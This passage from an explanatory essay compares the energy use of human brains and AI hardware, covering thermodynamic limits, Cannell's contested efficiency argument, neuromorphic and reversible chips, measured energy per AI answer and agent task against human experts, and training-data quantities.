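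Hinton's proposal supports Chirimuuta's claim that medium independence uses extra energy. But it also weakens the link between energy efficiency and living cells, because his mortal computers could be electronic. Chirimuuta acknowledges that today's AI models are arguably medium dependent in practice, since running them is feasible only on specialized chips, and that engineers may find principles in the brain that save energy in other materials.

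A chip's work also depends on its medium in practice. A person with pencil and paper, doing one operation every ten seconds, would need more than 300 million years to copy one second of an H100 chip's work. A chip's difficulty in copying a brain doesn't show how well the chip could reason by a method that suited it, just as the person's slowness doesn't show that chips are better at thinking than people.

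### From a direction to a number

Chirimuuta gives reasons to expect that copying a brain in silicon would take a lot of resources, but she doesn't calculate how many. She says researchers could still estimate the computing needed to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in a neural circuit. That estimate would show whether the obstacle is the energy available with current technology or a need for resources on a cosmic scale, since her argument is compatible with either.

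She does say that even brain-sized networks of very simple neurons would have energy costs that only the richest technology companies could afford. This looks too pessimistic, at least for running a network that already exists. On the earlier estimates, the chips needed to hold a human brain's synapses would draw at most about 1.25 megawatts, which is $125 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips would cost far more than the electricity, and training might too.

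If reasoning depends on the fast chemistry inside synapses, the 10^21 FLOP/s estimated above would take about 700 megawatts on H100s, before allowing for memory and idle time. Running one mind would therefore take about the output of a large power station. A shortcut like the seven-layer network described earlier might reduce this. That network needs roughly a thousandth of the computing of a detailed neuron model, though it reproduces none of the slower chemistry involved in learning.

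Simulating the whole brain at the level of molecules would be out of reach. At Markram's figure of 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, the simulation would need almost 3 × 10^17 watts on H100s, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even chips a million times more efficient would need nearly 300 gigawatts, about six times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2024.

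## Could any computer be built that uses less energy than the brain?

A chip a million times more efficient than today's would change most of these comparisons, if physics allows one. Certain operations need a physical minimum of energy, and both brains and chips use far more than that. But any practical machine needs more than the minimum, because it also has to be reliable, reasonably fast and wired together. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, has argued that, given these needs, the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency any ordinary computer could reach.

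### The least energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. Imagine a bit as a box with a partition down the middle and a single particle inside. If the particle is on the left, the bit is 0, and if it is on the right, the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the particle ends up on the left, wherever it started. This reduces two possible positions to one. Entropy measures the number of possible arrangements, and for W equally likely arrangements it is

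S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. When W falls from 2 to 1, the entropy of the bit falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T to their entropy, so

Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry with a similar derivation, calls the result "somewhat disputed", but experiments support it. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first measurement of the heat from erasing a single bit. The physicists used a laser to trap a tiny bead in a pair of neighbouring wells, then tracked it as it moved between them. The heat came close to the limit when they erased the bit slowly.

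At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, the limit is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

This figure gives the limit method's total of about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second for a 20-watt brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, that is seven million erasures per operation. NIST, the US standards agency, puts the brain at 10^18 operations per second, which still allows about 7,000 erasures for each. Multiplying two short numbers shouldn't need nearly that many, so on these estimates the Landauer limit allows a machine that uses far less energy than a brain.

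### Why practical machines need more

A bit keeps its value because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1. The random jostling of atoms sometimes pushes the bit over the barrier by mistake. For a barrier of energy E, the chance of this is roughly

P(error) ≈ e^(−E/kT)

If the energy barrier E is only kT ln 2, the chance of an error is one half, so the bit's value is random. Engineers often use a barrier of around 1 electronvolt (eV), or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. That is about 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, and it reduces the chance of an error to about 2 in 10^17. A chip with 10 billion switches, each switching a billion times per second, would still make more than 100 errors a second. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study of the standard kind of silicon chip, estimates that reliability raises the minimum energy by a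 factor of ten to a hundred.

Speed also takes energy. The bead experiment came close to the limit only when the physicists moved the bead slowly, because pushing anything quickly through its surroundings creates extra heat. A processor can't work that slowly, because it has to erase bits in less than a billionth of a second.

Wiring often takes the most energy of all. To send a bit along an ordinary wire, a chip charges the wire up to a certain voltage, which uses about

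E = ½CV²

where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wire holds per volt. According to Ho and colleagues, wires on chips have a capacitance of about 2 trillionths of a farad per centimetre, and engineers have barely reduced this in one or two decades. At one volt, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 10^-13 joules, or more than 30 million times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues also report that sending one bit across a whole chip takes about four times as much energy as a complete 16-bit arithmetic operation.

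### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

In his 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates the minimum energy for the brain's wiring and for its synapses, and compares both with what the brain uses.

He starts from a reliable bit, which he takes to need about 1 eV, or 0.1 eV if the machine can tolerate frequent errors. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron at these energies. He assumes that a signal has to pay for one bit at every tile. A wire therefore needs about 1 eV, or roughly 10^-19 joules, per bit per nanometre. That is 10^-13 joules per millimetre, which matches the figure for real chips. With about a billion metres of axons and dendrites carrying an average of 10 bits per second, the brain needs at least

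10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

Cannell counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one analogue multiplication, or at most about ten simple operations. At an average of one spike every two seconds, the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 of these operations per second. He assumes the more precise synapses work to about eight bits. In an analogue signal, each extra bit of precision takes four times as many charged particles, just as it took four times the power in Sarpeshkar's circuits, so eight bits take roughly 100,000 particles. Each particle needs a little under 0.1 eV, so one synaptic operation needs about 10^-15 joules, and all of them together need 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell adds that roughly 100,000 ions cross the membrane when a real synapse transmits a signal.

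These minimums add up to 1 or 2 watts. Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, less than the measured 17 to 20, and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. He thinks the brain's slowness is part of the same design, because a brain-like machine that ran a thousand times faster would need about a thousand times the power, or 10 kilowatts, and would be hard to cool.

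Cannell also explains why GPUs use so much more energy than a brain to run a brain-sized network. If a GPU had to read 10^15 bits of synapse strengths from memory 3 centimetres away for every update, each update would take 3,000 joules at his figure for wires. At 100 updates per second, that is 300 kilowatts. In a brain, only the neurons' outputs travel long distances, and they amount to about 10,000 times less data.

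He limits the claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers. So even if he is right about everything else, his argument doesn't cover every kind of reasoning, and it doesn't fully establish the answers claim (that reaching the same answers takes more energy in silicon, whatever the method).

### The prize contest

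Cannell's conclusion attracted attention because he used it to argue that AI would not suddenly far surpass people. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired the essay but couldn't judge the physics, announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. More than 100 comments and several essays followed.

One of the critics, who writes as DaemonicSigil, objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but doesn't have to waste the energy used to raise it. A machine can recover most of that energy when it lowers the barrier, much as a counterweight stores energy when a drawbridge is lowered and helps to raise it again. In principle, only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Cannell replied that every ordinary computer turns all of this energy into heat, and that the bare Landauer limit applies only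 to a bit that is erased infinitely slowly or is no more reliable than a coin toss. DaemonicSigil seems right about the physics, because a slow enough erasure can be both very reliable and close to the limit. But Cannell is right that existing chips don't recover the energy.

DaemonicSigil also pointed out that a machine need not multiply with analogue signals. An eight-bit analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 eV by Cannell's figures, while erasing the 16 bits that go into a digital one takes at least about 0.3 eV. Cannell objected that this ignores the switches and wires in any real multiplier. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that an eight-bit multiplier would switch at least 120 transistors, which would take 120 eV at 1 eV each. If each transistor also charged 50 nanometres of wire at Cannell's rate, the total would again be about 6,000 eV. So the practical advantage of digital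 multiplication depends on whether Cannell's rate for wires is right.

DaemonicSigil argued that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. The physicist Steven Byrnes agreed in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* and rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles, each copying the signal to the next. The voltage on a short wire in a chip rises everywhere at practically the same time, so there is no reason each nanometre must use energy.

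*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel's account of the result, reproduces a counterexample from a commenter called spxtr, a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. With a 1-watt input signal, the cable turns about 0.9 watts into heat but can in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. That is about 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, well over 100 times less than the lowest figure Cannell had given for a wire, 10^-14.

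According to Byrnes, real chips come so close to Cannell's figure because of an engineering choice, not a law of physics. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly above the noise. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about half a million times the energy they need. Better designs might put a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or replace transistors with tiny mechanical switches. Byrnes thinks several such designs are physically sound, and some have worked in laboratories, but he doesn't expect manufacturers to adopt them soon. He also agreed with Cannell that light and superconductors are unlikely to replace most of the wiring inside chips.

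Cannell replied to his critics that he had always meant only conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and that he should have said so more consistently. A limit on conventional computers can inform forecasts for the next decade or two, but it can't support a claim about every possible computer.

Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who also co-wrote the chip study with Ho and Besiroglu. He judged the entries on whether they brought new technical arguments and described himself as a layman, so the result wasn't an expert verdict. He had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but by the end of the contest he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found Cannell's points about the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy sensible. Those points don't depend on the tile model, because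 wires in ordinary chips use a lot of energy whether or not the model explains why.

### How much better can ordinary chips get?

Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling for conventional chips by working out the least energy that switches, wires and leaking current could use. For the switches alone, the ceiling is

operations per joule = 1 / (Q × N)

where Q is the heat from switching one transistor and N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation. They take Q to be between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, and N to be between 30 and 3,000 for arithmetic on four-bit numbers. This gives anything from 3 × 10^14 to 10^18 operations per joule. After including wires and leakage, their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15, about 200 times what chips achieved in 2023. They aim to be right to within a factor of ten.

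Chips have used up little of that room for improvement since. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which went into volume production in 2026, at about 2.5 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule at its peak, and the ceiling is about 190 times higher. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for GPU efficiency. At that rate, chips would reach the ceiling in around 20 years. But an older model of the smallest workable transistors, which Cannell used, implied that GPUs could become only about three times as efficient as those of 2021.

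The next table applies Rubin's peak figure and the estimated ceiling to some of the brain models from the earlier H100 comparison.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s for a whole brain | Power on Rubin | Power at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich model | 10^15 | 40 W | 0.2 W |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 10^17 | 4 kW | 21 W |
| Seven-layer network | 10^21 | 40 MW | 210 kW |
| Detailed branching model | 10^24 | 40 GW | 210 MW |

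A conventional chip at the efficiency ceiling would match the brain's 20 watts if copying a brain took about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. So if simple neuron models are good enough, the copying claim (that reproducing the brain's process takes more energy in silicon) could be true of today's chips but false of later conventional ones. If a copy needs something like the seven-layer network, no conventional chip will ever run it on as little energy as a brain uses, though a large building's power supply could run it.

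The table favors chips because it leaves out the energy for memory and assumes that four-bit arithmetic is precise enough, which is doubtful for the detailed models. Memory is the more serious problem, as it was for the H100. Even the largest of 170 AI chips and systems in a survey cited by *More than MACs* stores only 288 gigabytes.

The same paper compares chips and brains one operation at a time, without assuming any model of a neuron. It multiplies the brain's number of synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes per second and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 systems fall below the lower figure, but some that use four-bit or eight-bit numbers reach or exceed it. The paper projects that, if the trend continues, a digital multiplication could within a decade use no more energy than a synaptic operation.

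But as a commenter on the contest's result pointed out, a multiplication and a synaptic operation aren't the same kind of thing. A chip's FLOP/s rating describes work that a user can get from the chip, which takes in pairs of numbers and returns their products. Nobody can use a brain's synapses that way. A person who takes a few minutes to multiply two decimal numbers achieves less than 0.01 FLOP/s. Efficient synapses therefore don't prove that the brain reasons with the fewest possible operations.

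### Chips that borrow from the brain

Some engineers are trying to bring computers' energy use closer to the brain's by changing how chips work. Riaz's 2026 overview, *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power as a human brain*, describes cameras modelled on the retina, in which each pixel responds only when the scene changes. They use a fraction of the power of an ordinary camera. Riaz expects neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. But neuromorphic chips gain efficiency by computing more slowly, says Shantanu Chakrabartty, an engineer quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *More efficient computing through stochastic thermodynamics*.

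In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a small language model to run on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. The model has 370 million parameters and a design that replaces most multiplications with additions. They compared it with ordinary language models on a small GPU of the kind used in robots and other devices. In preliminary results, Loihi 2 produced text up to three times as fast with half the energy. Some of the gain may come from the model rather than the chip, because the comparison changed both. The largest language models also have thousands of times as many parameters as this one. Even a twofold saving is small next to the factors of a thousand or more in the table.

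Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can simulate 1.15 billion simple neurons on at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion eight-bit operations per joule, which is within the range that *More than MACs* gives for synapses. But Intel ran the test on an artificial network with nine-tenths of its connections removed, and fed it random noise. The test measured the machine's capacity for arithmetic and didn't compare its energy use with a GPU's on any useful task.

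IBM's NorthPole chip keeps a whole network in memory beside its processing units, so it doesn't have to fetch parameters from a separate memory chip. In 2023 IBM's researchers reported that it classified images with 25 times less energy per image than a GPU made with a similar process. The following year they ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards produced about 28,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token.

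IBM says this was about 73 times as efficient as the GPU that responded fastest. That ratio depends on the baseline, because GPUs save energy by answering many users at once, which delays each answer. A GPU set up for speed therefore uses more energy per answer. NorthPole also has only 224 megabytes of memory per chip, so just storing a model with a trillion four-bit parameters would take more than 2,000 chips. In 2025 IBM described a rack of 288 cards that ran copies of a model with 8 billion parameters on 30 kilowatts. Its peak rate works out at about 4 trillion four-bit operations per joule, which is below Rubin's, although NorthPole uses a much older manufacturing process.

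Analogue in-memory chips go further and use electric currents to multiply and add, as in Hinton's mortal computers. In 2023 IBM researchers used five such chips, holding 45 million parameters, for the main part of a speech transcription system. They measured up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, with accuracy close to that of ordinary software. For language models, the largest claimed savings are still projections. In 2025 Nathan Leroux and colleagues designed an analogue circuit for attention, the step in which a language model weighs earlier words to predict the next one. Their simulations suggest that it could use up to 10,000 times less energy than a GPU for that step, with text quality similar to that of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A whole system would probably save less, because attention is only part of the work and converting between analogue and digital signals also takes energy.

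Computers made with living neurons are, for now, much less energy-efficient than the brain. In 2022 researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities reported that a dish of about 800,000 neurons had learned to play the video game Pong slightly better within five minutes. They compared it with similar cultures that received no useful feedback about the game, so the experiment tested learning, not energy use. The company has since sold a machine called the CL1, and it says a rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts. That is about 30 watts per machine, more than a human brain uses, for a culture with roughly a hundred-thousandth as many neurons. Much of that power presumably goes to the equipment that keeps the cells alive and records their signals, which larger cultures could share among more neurons.

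### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid it. Ordinary circuits erase information constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs a 0, the output doesn't show which of the other three combinations went in. A reversible gate outputs enough extra bits to recover its inputs.

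*Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, a survey of the theory, traces the idea of saving energy this way to Charles Bennett in 1973. In Bennett's method, the computer keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which clears the record without erasing it. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of memory. Later researchers found ways to reduce either one by increasing the other. The computer also has to run slowly to waste little energy.

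David Wolpert, a physicist who works on the energy needs of computation, doubts that reversible computing would save energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he argues that the computer still has to erase its old input before it can take a new one, which cancels the savings. He says most physicists who study such questions regard reversible computing as a non-starter. His objection seems strongest for short calculations. A long one might start with a thousand bits and produce a billion intermediate results, and erasing only the thousand bits would take much less energy than erasing everything.

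No known law of physics rules out a useful reversible computer, so whether anyone can build one is an engineering question. Vaire, a start-up working on reversible chips, has made test circuits that recover part of the energy used each time they switch, and supporters project that such chips could eventually be 4,000 times as efficient as today's. Cannell thinks reversible computers may matter one day but says hardly anyone is working on them. Reversible computers are too uncertain to include in a forecast for the next decade, but anyone who claims that no computer could ever use less energy than the brain has to rule them out.

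## For the same piece of work, who uses less energy now, a person or an AI system?

AI systems already do many jobs that people do, so researchers can test the claim about answers on today's machines, whatever process those machines use. The test doesn't require reversible computers, which may never be built.

### From a data centre to one answer

The fair comparison is between the energy a person and an AI system each use to finish the same task equally well. The common comparison of the brain's 20 watts with a data centre's megawatts is misleading because a data centre works for a huge number of people at once.

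In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules), about as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, but at 0.24 watt-hours per prompt it could answer about 116,000 prompts a second. To match that rate, five million people would each have to answer a prompt every 43 seconds.

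According to TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, Google's figure includes ordinary processors, memory, idle machines and cooling as well as the AI chips. Counting only the chips while they are working gives 0.10 Wh, which Google calls an underestimate. No one outside Google has verified the data, but other estimates are similar to the full figure. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, cites 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, from OpenAI's Sam Altman, and roughly 0.3 Wh from the research group Epoch AI. A human brain uses about that much energy in a minute.

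But we can't tell from these figures what the prompts asked for or whether the answers were any good. Someone who knows the capital of France can say it in two seconds, during which the brain uses 40 joules, far less than a median prompt. Rewriting an awkward email might take five minutes and 6,000 joules, about seven times as much as the prompt.

### Energy per word

*More than MACs* compares people and language models by the energy they use per word. The median speed of conversation is about 200 words a minute, so a brain running at 20 watts uses 6 joules per word. For the AI systems, the paper uses published measurements of 12 models on NVIDIA chips and assumes two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people did.

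Assuming two tokens per word favors people, because English text usually needs fewer. But speaking a word and generating one aren't the same amount of work. People talk much faster than they can write a careful argument, and a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before giving a short answer. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence about reasoning than about fluent language.

The result also depends on batching, which means processing many users' requests together. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can use one fetch for everyone in the batch. *More than MACs* describes the energy per token as roughly

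E(b) = (m × b + k) / b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy that each request needs for itself and k is the energy of loading the model. Suppose m is 0.5 joules and k is 30. A single user's token takes 30.5 joules, but with 20 users each token takes 2 joules, and with 100 users 0.8. Very large batches save little more. A brain can't share its work among conversations in this way, but it doesn't need to, because its memory and processing are in the same place.

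*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared a server with eight H100 chips handling one request at a time, without batching, with the same server running full. Energy per token was 6.6 times higher on average with single requests, because the server produced 11 times fewer tokens while its power fell by only a third. Handling one request at a time, the chips used between 9.8 and 33 joules per token, depending on the model. At two tokens per word, that is 20 to 66 joules per word, well above the brain's 6. A language model's advantage in energy per word therefore depends partly on the server handling many users' requests at once.

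### Writing a page

The best-known comparison of finished work is a 2024 study of writing and illustration by Bill Tomlinson and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. They compared carbon emissions rather than energy. They assumed a writer produces 300 words an hour, based on Mark Twain's speed, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. For the writer's emissions, they used 50 minutes' worth of an average resident's yearly total, or about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide for an American and 180 for an Indian. ChatGPT emitted about 2 grams per page, including a share of the emissions from its training. They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image.

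Critics objected that most of a person's emissions come from things like driving, heating and eating, which the writer would do anyway. The study also didn't test whether the pages were equally good.

The first objection greatly reduces the ratio but doesn't reverse it. Over 50 minutes, a brain alone uses about 17 Wh, 50 to 70 times the estimates for a chatbot answer. A 30-watt laptop would add another 25 Wh. The objection about quality is more serious. If the writer needs 40 minutes to correct the chatbot's page, most of the saving disappears, and if the page is useless, there is no saving.

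### The energy used by reasoning models

Many language models can now write out long reasoning before they answer. Yang and Armour tested 86 openly available models on seven benchmarks, and in 44 cases they ran the same model on the same hardware with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used about 3.7 times as much energy on average. The median gain in score was only 4.5 points, and eight of the 44 scored lower with reasoning on, partly because they reached the length limit before giving an answer.

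When Yang and Armour let four of the models write more, the models' scores on a mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, but energy use rose by up to 6.1 times. Tokens near the end of a long answer took two to five times as much energy as those near the start. As an answer grows, the system has to keep more text in memory for that request, so it can process fewer requests at once.

The competition is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which gives strong high-school students three hours to solve 15 problems. Every answer is a number, so results are easy to check. Yang and Armour found 29 combinations of model and settings that got at least 80 per cent right. These combinations used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, including the energy used on wrong answers.

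We can estimate how much energy the students' brains used, though the study didn't measure it. Three hours at 20 watts is 60 Wh. A student who solves 12 problems, or 80 per cent, uses 5 Wh per correct answer, and one who solves five uses 12 Wh. The models' figures cover only the GPUs. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that total energy is about 1.7 times what the active chips use, which would raise the models' range to 2.6 to 85 Wh per correct answer. The most efficient model would then use about half as much energy as the brain of the student who solves 12, and the least efficient would use 17 times as much.

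*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found higher energy use for AI. It measured a whole computer and found that a model used 313,000 joules per AIME problem with reasoning on and 178,000 with it off. The first figure is 87 Wh, more than a brain uses in four hours. The computer's GPU used about 17.5 joules per token, which is within the range Yang and Armour measured without batching, so part of the difference between the studies may come from how many requests the computer was serving at once.

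These results count against any general claim that brains use less energy to reach the same answers. Some machines now use less energy than brains for at least one kind of reasoning that most people find very hard. But energy use varies widely between AI systems. Yang and Armour found differences of up to 27 times among models with similar benchmark scores.

### Agents that do professional work

An AI agent works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. The most useful study of agents is *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), because it measures both energy and quality. It used 220 tasks, five for each of 44 occupations, from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments with recorded expert times. An AI judge compared the agent's work with an expert's without being told which was which, and the agent succeeded if it won or tied.

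GLM 5.2, the model that produced the most valuable work, used an average of 430,000 joules per task, which would power a brain for about six hours. Its runs took 23 minutes on average.

On software developers' tasks, such as building website features, the AI agent used 355,000 joules per task and succeeded at four of the five. Dividing the energy of all five attempts by the four successes gives about 444,000 joules per success. The experts took an average of 3.67 hours on the tasks where the agent succeeded, which comes to 264,000 joules for a brain running at 20 watts. By this measure, the agent used about 1.7 times as much energy as the expert's brain.

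Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model than GLM 5.2, saved about two-thirds as much expert time with less than a quarter of the energy. Gemma used 26 watt-hours for each hour of expert time it saved, compared with 73 for GLM. That is close to the 20 watt-hours a brain uses in an hour, though the value of Gemma's work was only 56 per cent of GLM's.

The number of chips also affects energy use. With a third model, eight H100 chips finished only 22 per cent sooner than one but used 3.2 times the energy, and the quality was almost the same. People who want answers quickly may therefore use much more energy than the task requires.

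The judge is the weakest part of the study. When human experts reviewed 32 of GLM's results, they agreed with the judge on 23. Five tasks per occupation are also too few for precise ratios. We can conclude little more from the figures than that the agent's and the expert's energy use are often within a factor of ten of each other.

### How much of the person should count?

In the software example, the AI system uses 1.7 times as much energy as the brain, but other reasonable ways of counting can reverse the result. The following table covers the same tasks but varies what the comparison includes. A ratio below 1 means the AI system uses less energy.

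| What the comparison counts | AI system's energy divided by the person's |
|---|---|
| Only the extra energy a brain uses for hard thinking, 0.85 watts | 40 |
| The whole brain, 20 watts | 1.7 |
| The whole brain, with four AI attempts at every task | 5.4 |
| The brain and a 30-watt laptop | 0.7 |
| The whole body, 100 watts | 0.3 |
| The whole body, with fuel for producing food and electricity | 0.08 |
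| The whole body and upbringing, with AI training shared over 10 billion tasks | 0.09 |
| The same, with AI training shared over 10 million tasks | 3.5 |
| An average American's total energy use, about 9,000 watts | less than 0.01 |

The row for four attempts assumes that the agent solves every task. Across all occupations, four attempts took about four times the energy of one but raised the value of the successful work by only 26 per cent. An agent that stopped after its first success would waste less energy, but somebody would have to recognize the success.

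The fuel row is based on two assumptions: farming, processing and transport use 10 joules of fuel for each joule of food, a rough figure for a rich country, and a power station burns 2.5 joules of fuel for each joule of electricity. If the comparison includes the fuel used to produce a person's food, it should also include the fuel used to generate the computer's electricity.

Training makes the biggest difference to the AI system's energy use. *More than MACs* estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as 25 years of human life. At 100 watts, a person uses about 22,000 kilowatt-hours in that time. Spread over a 72,000-hour career, this upbringing adds about 300 watt-hours to each hour of work. If training the AI system takes 50 million kilowatt-hours, as assumed in the table, it adds only 5 watt-hours per task over 10 billion tasks, but 5,000 over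 10 million.

Teaching a model to reason can take a lot of energy too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the final stage of training took 98,464 kilowatt-hours for the reasoning version of a model with 32 billion parameters, and 5,659 for the ordinary version. Most of the difference came from having the reasoning model generate huge numbers of long practice answers. Spread over a billion uses, the larger figure adds only about 0.1 Wh per use, but it would add much more per use for a specialist model with few users.

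The table leaves out chip manufacturing because neither Zeinali and colleagues nor Yang and Armour measured it. A 700-watt chip that runs for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, so making it would have to take thousands of kilowatt-hours to change these ratios much. Manufacturing would matter more for a chip that is idle most of the time.

The measurements also leave out human checking. Suppose an expert spends half an hour checking each result from the software agent and redoes the one in five that fails. Counting the energy used by the expert's whole body, the agent and the expert together use about 800,000 joules per task, compared with 1.3 million for an expert working alone. This raises the ratio from 0.3 to 0.6, and data-centre overhead would raise it further.

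As with the energy of a single thought, the right row depends on the question. For the claim about answers, the narrowest sensible comparison is between the whole brain and the computer. But if we count the fans and pumps that keep a chip working, we should also count the heart and lungs that keep a brain working, which makes the whole body the better match for a data centre. Tomlinson and colleagues counted an entire American lifestyle, so their comparison mostly reflects how Americans live.

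### Which tasks favour each side?

The AI system's energy advantage is clearest on routine text that a person would write slowly, provided the text needs little correction. It also uses less energy on jobs that a small specialized program can do, such as arithmetic. In *AI Work Quantization Model* (2025), a person and an AI system each classified 100 handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy. The person took 67 seconds, or 0.40 Wh of brain energy, and the machine took 27 seconds. A 30-watt laptop would use about 0.2 Wh in that time. This is weak evidence because it covers only one person and an easy task, but it is believable that the AI system used less energy.

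The brain uses less energy when the person already knows the answer, or when the AI system fails so often that its repeated attempts use more energy than the brain would. In the healthcare occupations that Zeinali and colleagues tested, GLM 5.2 matched the experts only 28 per cent of the time, so it used about 1.6 million joules per success, seven times as much as an expert's brain. If an AI system can't do a task at all, using more energy won't help.

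For professional work in general, the same calculation shows the brain using less energy than GLM 5.2 in all 13 occupation groups, by factors of 1.6 to 7. If the whole body is counted, at 100 watts, the AI system uses less energy in nine of the groups, all except law, sales, office administration and healthcare. These figures leave out data-centre overhead, which would narrow or reverse some of the close results.

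The comparison also changes when the expert uses AI, as many now do. Experts with AI help took 23 per cent less time, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often as it matched the work of experts alone. As a result, the time GLM 5.2 saved per joule fell by 65 per cent. To say which approach uses less energy in total, we would also need to know how much energy the experts' AI assistant used, which Zeinali and colleagues don't report.

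There are no comparable measurements for agents that work for hours. GLM 5.2's share of the hardware drew an average of about 316 watts during a task. At that rate, an eight-hour run would use 2.5 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 126 hours. The agent would have to work about 16 times as fast as a person to use less energy than the person's brain. On the successful software tasks, it was about 8.5 times as fast. The eight-hour estimate is extrapolated from short runs, and a longer job could take more energy per step as the text in memory grows, or less if the agent spends much of it waiting.

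Both of the main studies also had to use models that anybody can download, because outsiders can't measure the energy used by a company's private servers. A stronger private model might use more energy per attempt but need fewer attempts. There isn't yet a fair way to compare the energy people and AI systems use for original research, because nobody knows in advance how long a person would take or how to judge the result.

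## Do people need less experience than AI systems to learn to reason?

Experts and AI agents both need a great deal of earlier learning to do professional work, and measures of energy per task mostly leave out that learning. Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it learns a given skill from little experience or data. People learn language from far less text than today's AI systems do. People's advantage is much less clear when an educated person and a trained model both face something new, and models have overtaken people on one prominent test.

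### A lifetime of words

Recordings of family life suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 40 to 140 million by age 20. Reading for an hour a day at 240 words a minute adds about 5 million words a year. Someone who grows up in a talkative family and reads a lot might reach 300 million, so 100 million (10^8) is a reasonable round estimate for a young adult, give or take a factor of three.

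Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. The ratio is then

1.1 × 10^13 words / 10^8 words = 110,000

With the other figures, it could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 700,000. A person listening to 200 words a minute, day and night, would need about 100,000 years to hear all of Llama 3's training text.

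The ratio exaggerates the difference in one way, because the training text covers dozens of languages, several programming languages and more facts than any person knows. To find out how much text a model needs to learn ordinary language, researchers have to train one on about as many words as a child encounters.

### Training models on a child's quantity of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, does this. Entrants in its two main tracks train a language model on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026). One of the main tests presents pairs of sentences such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

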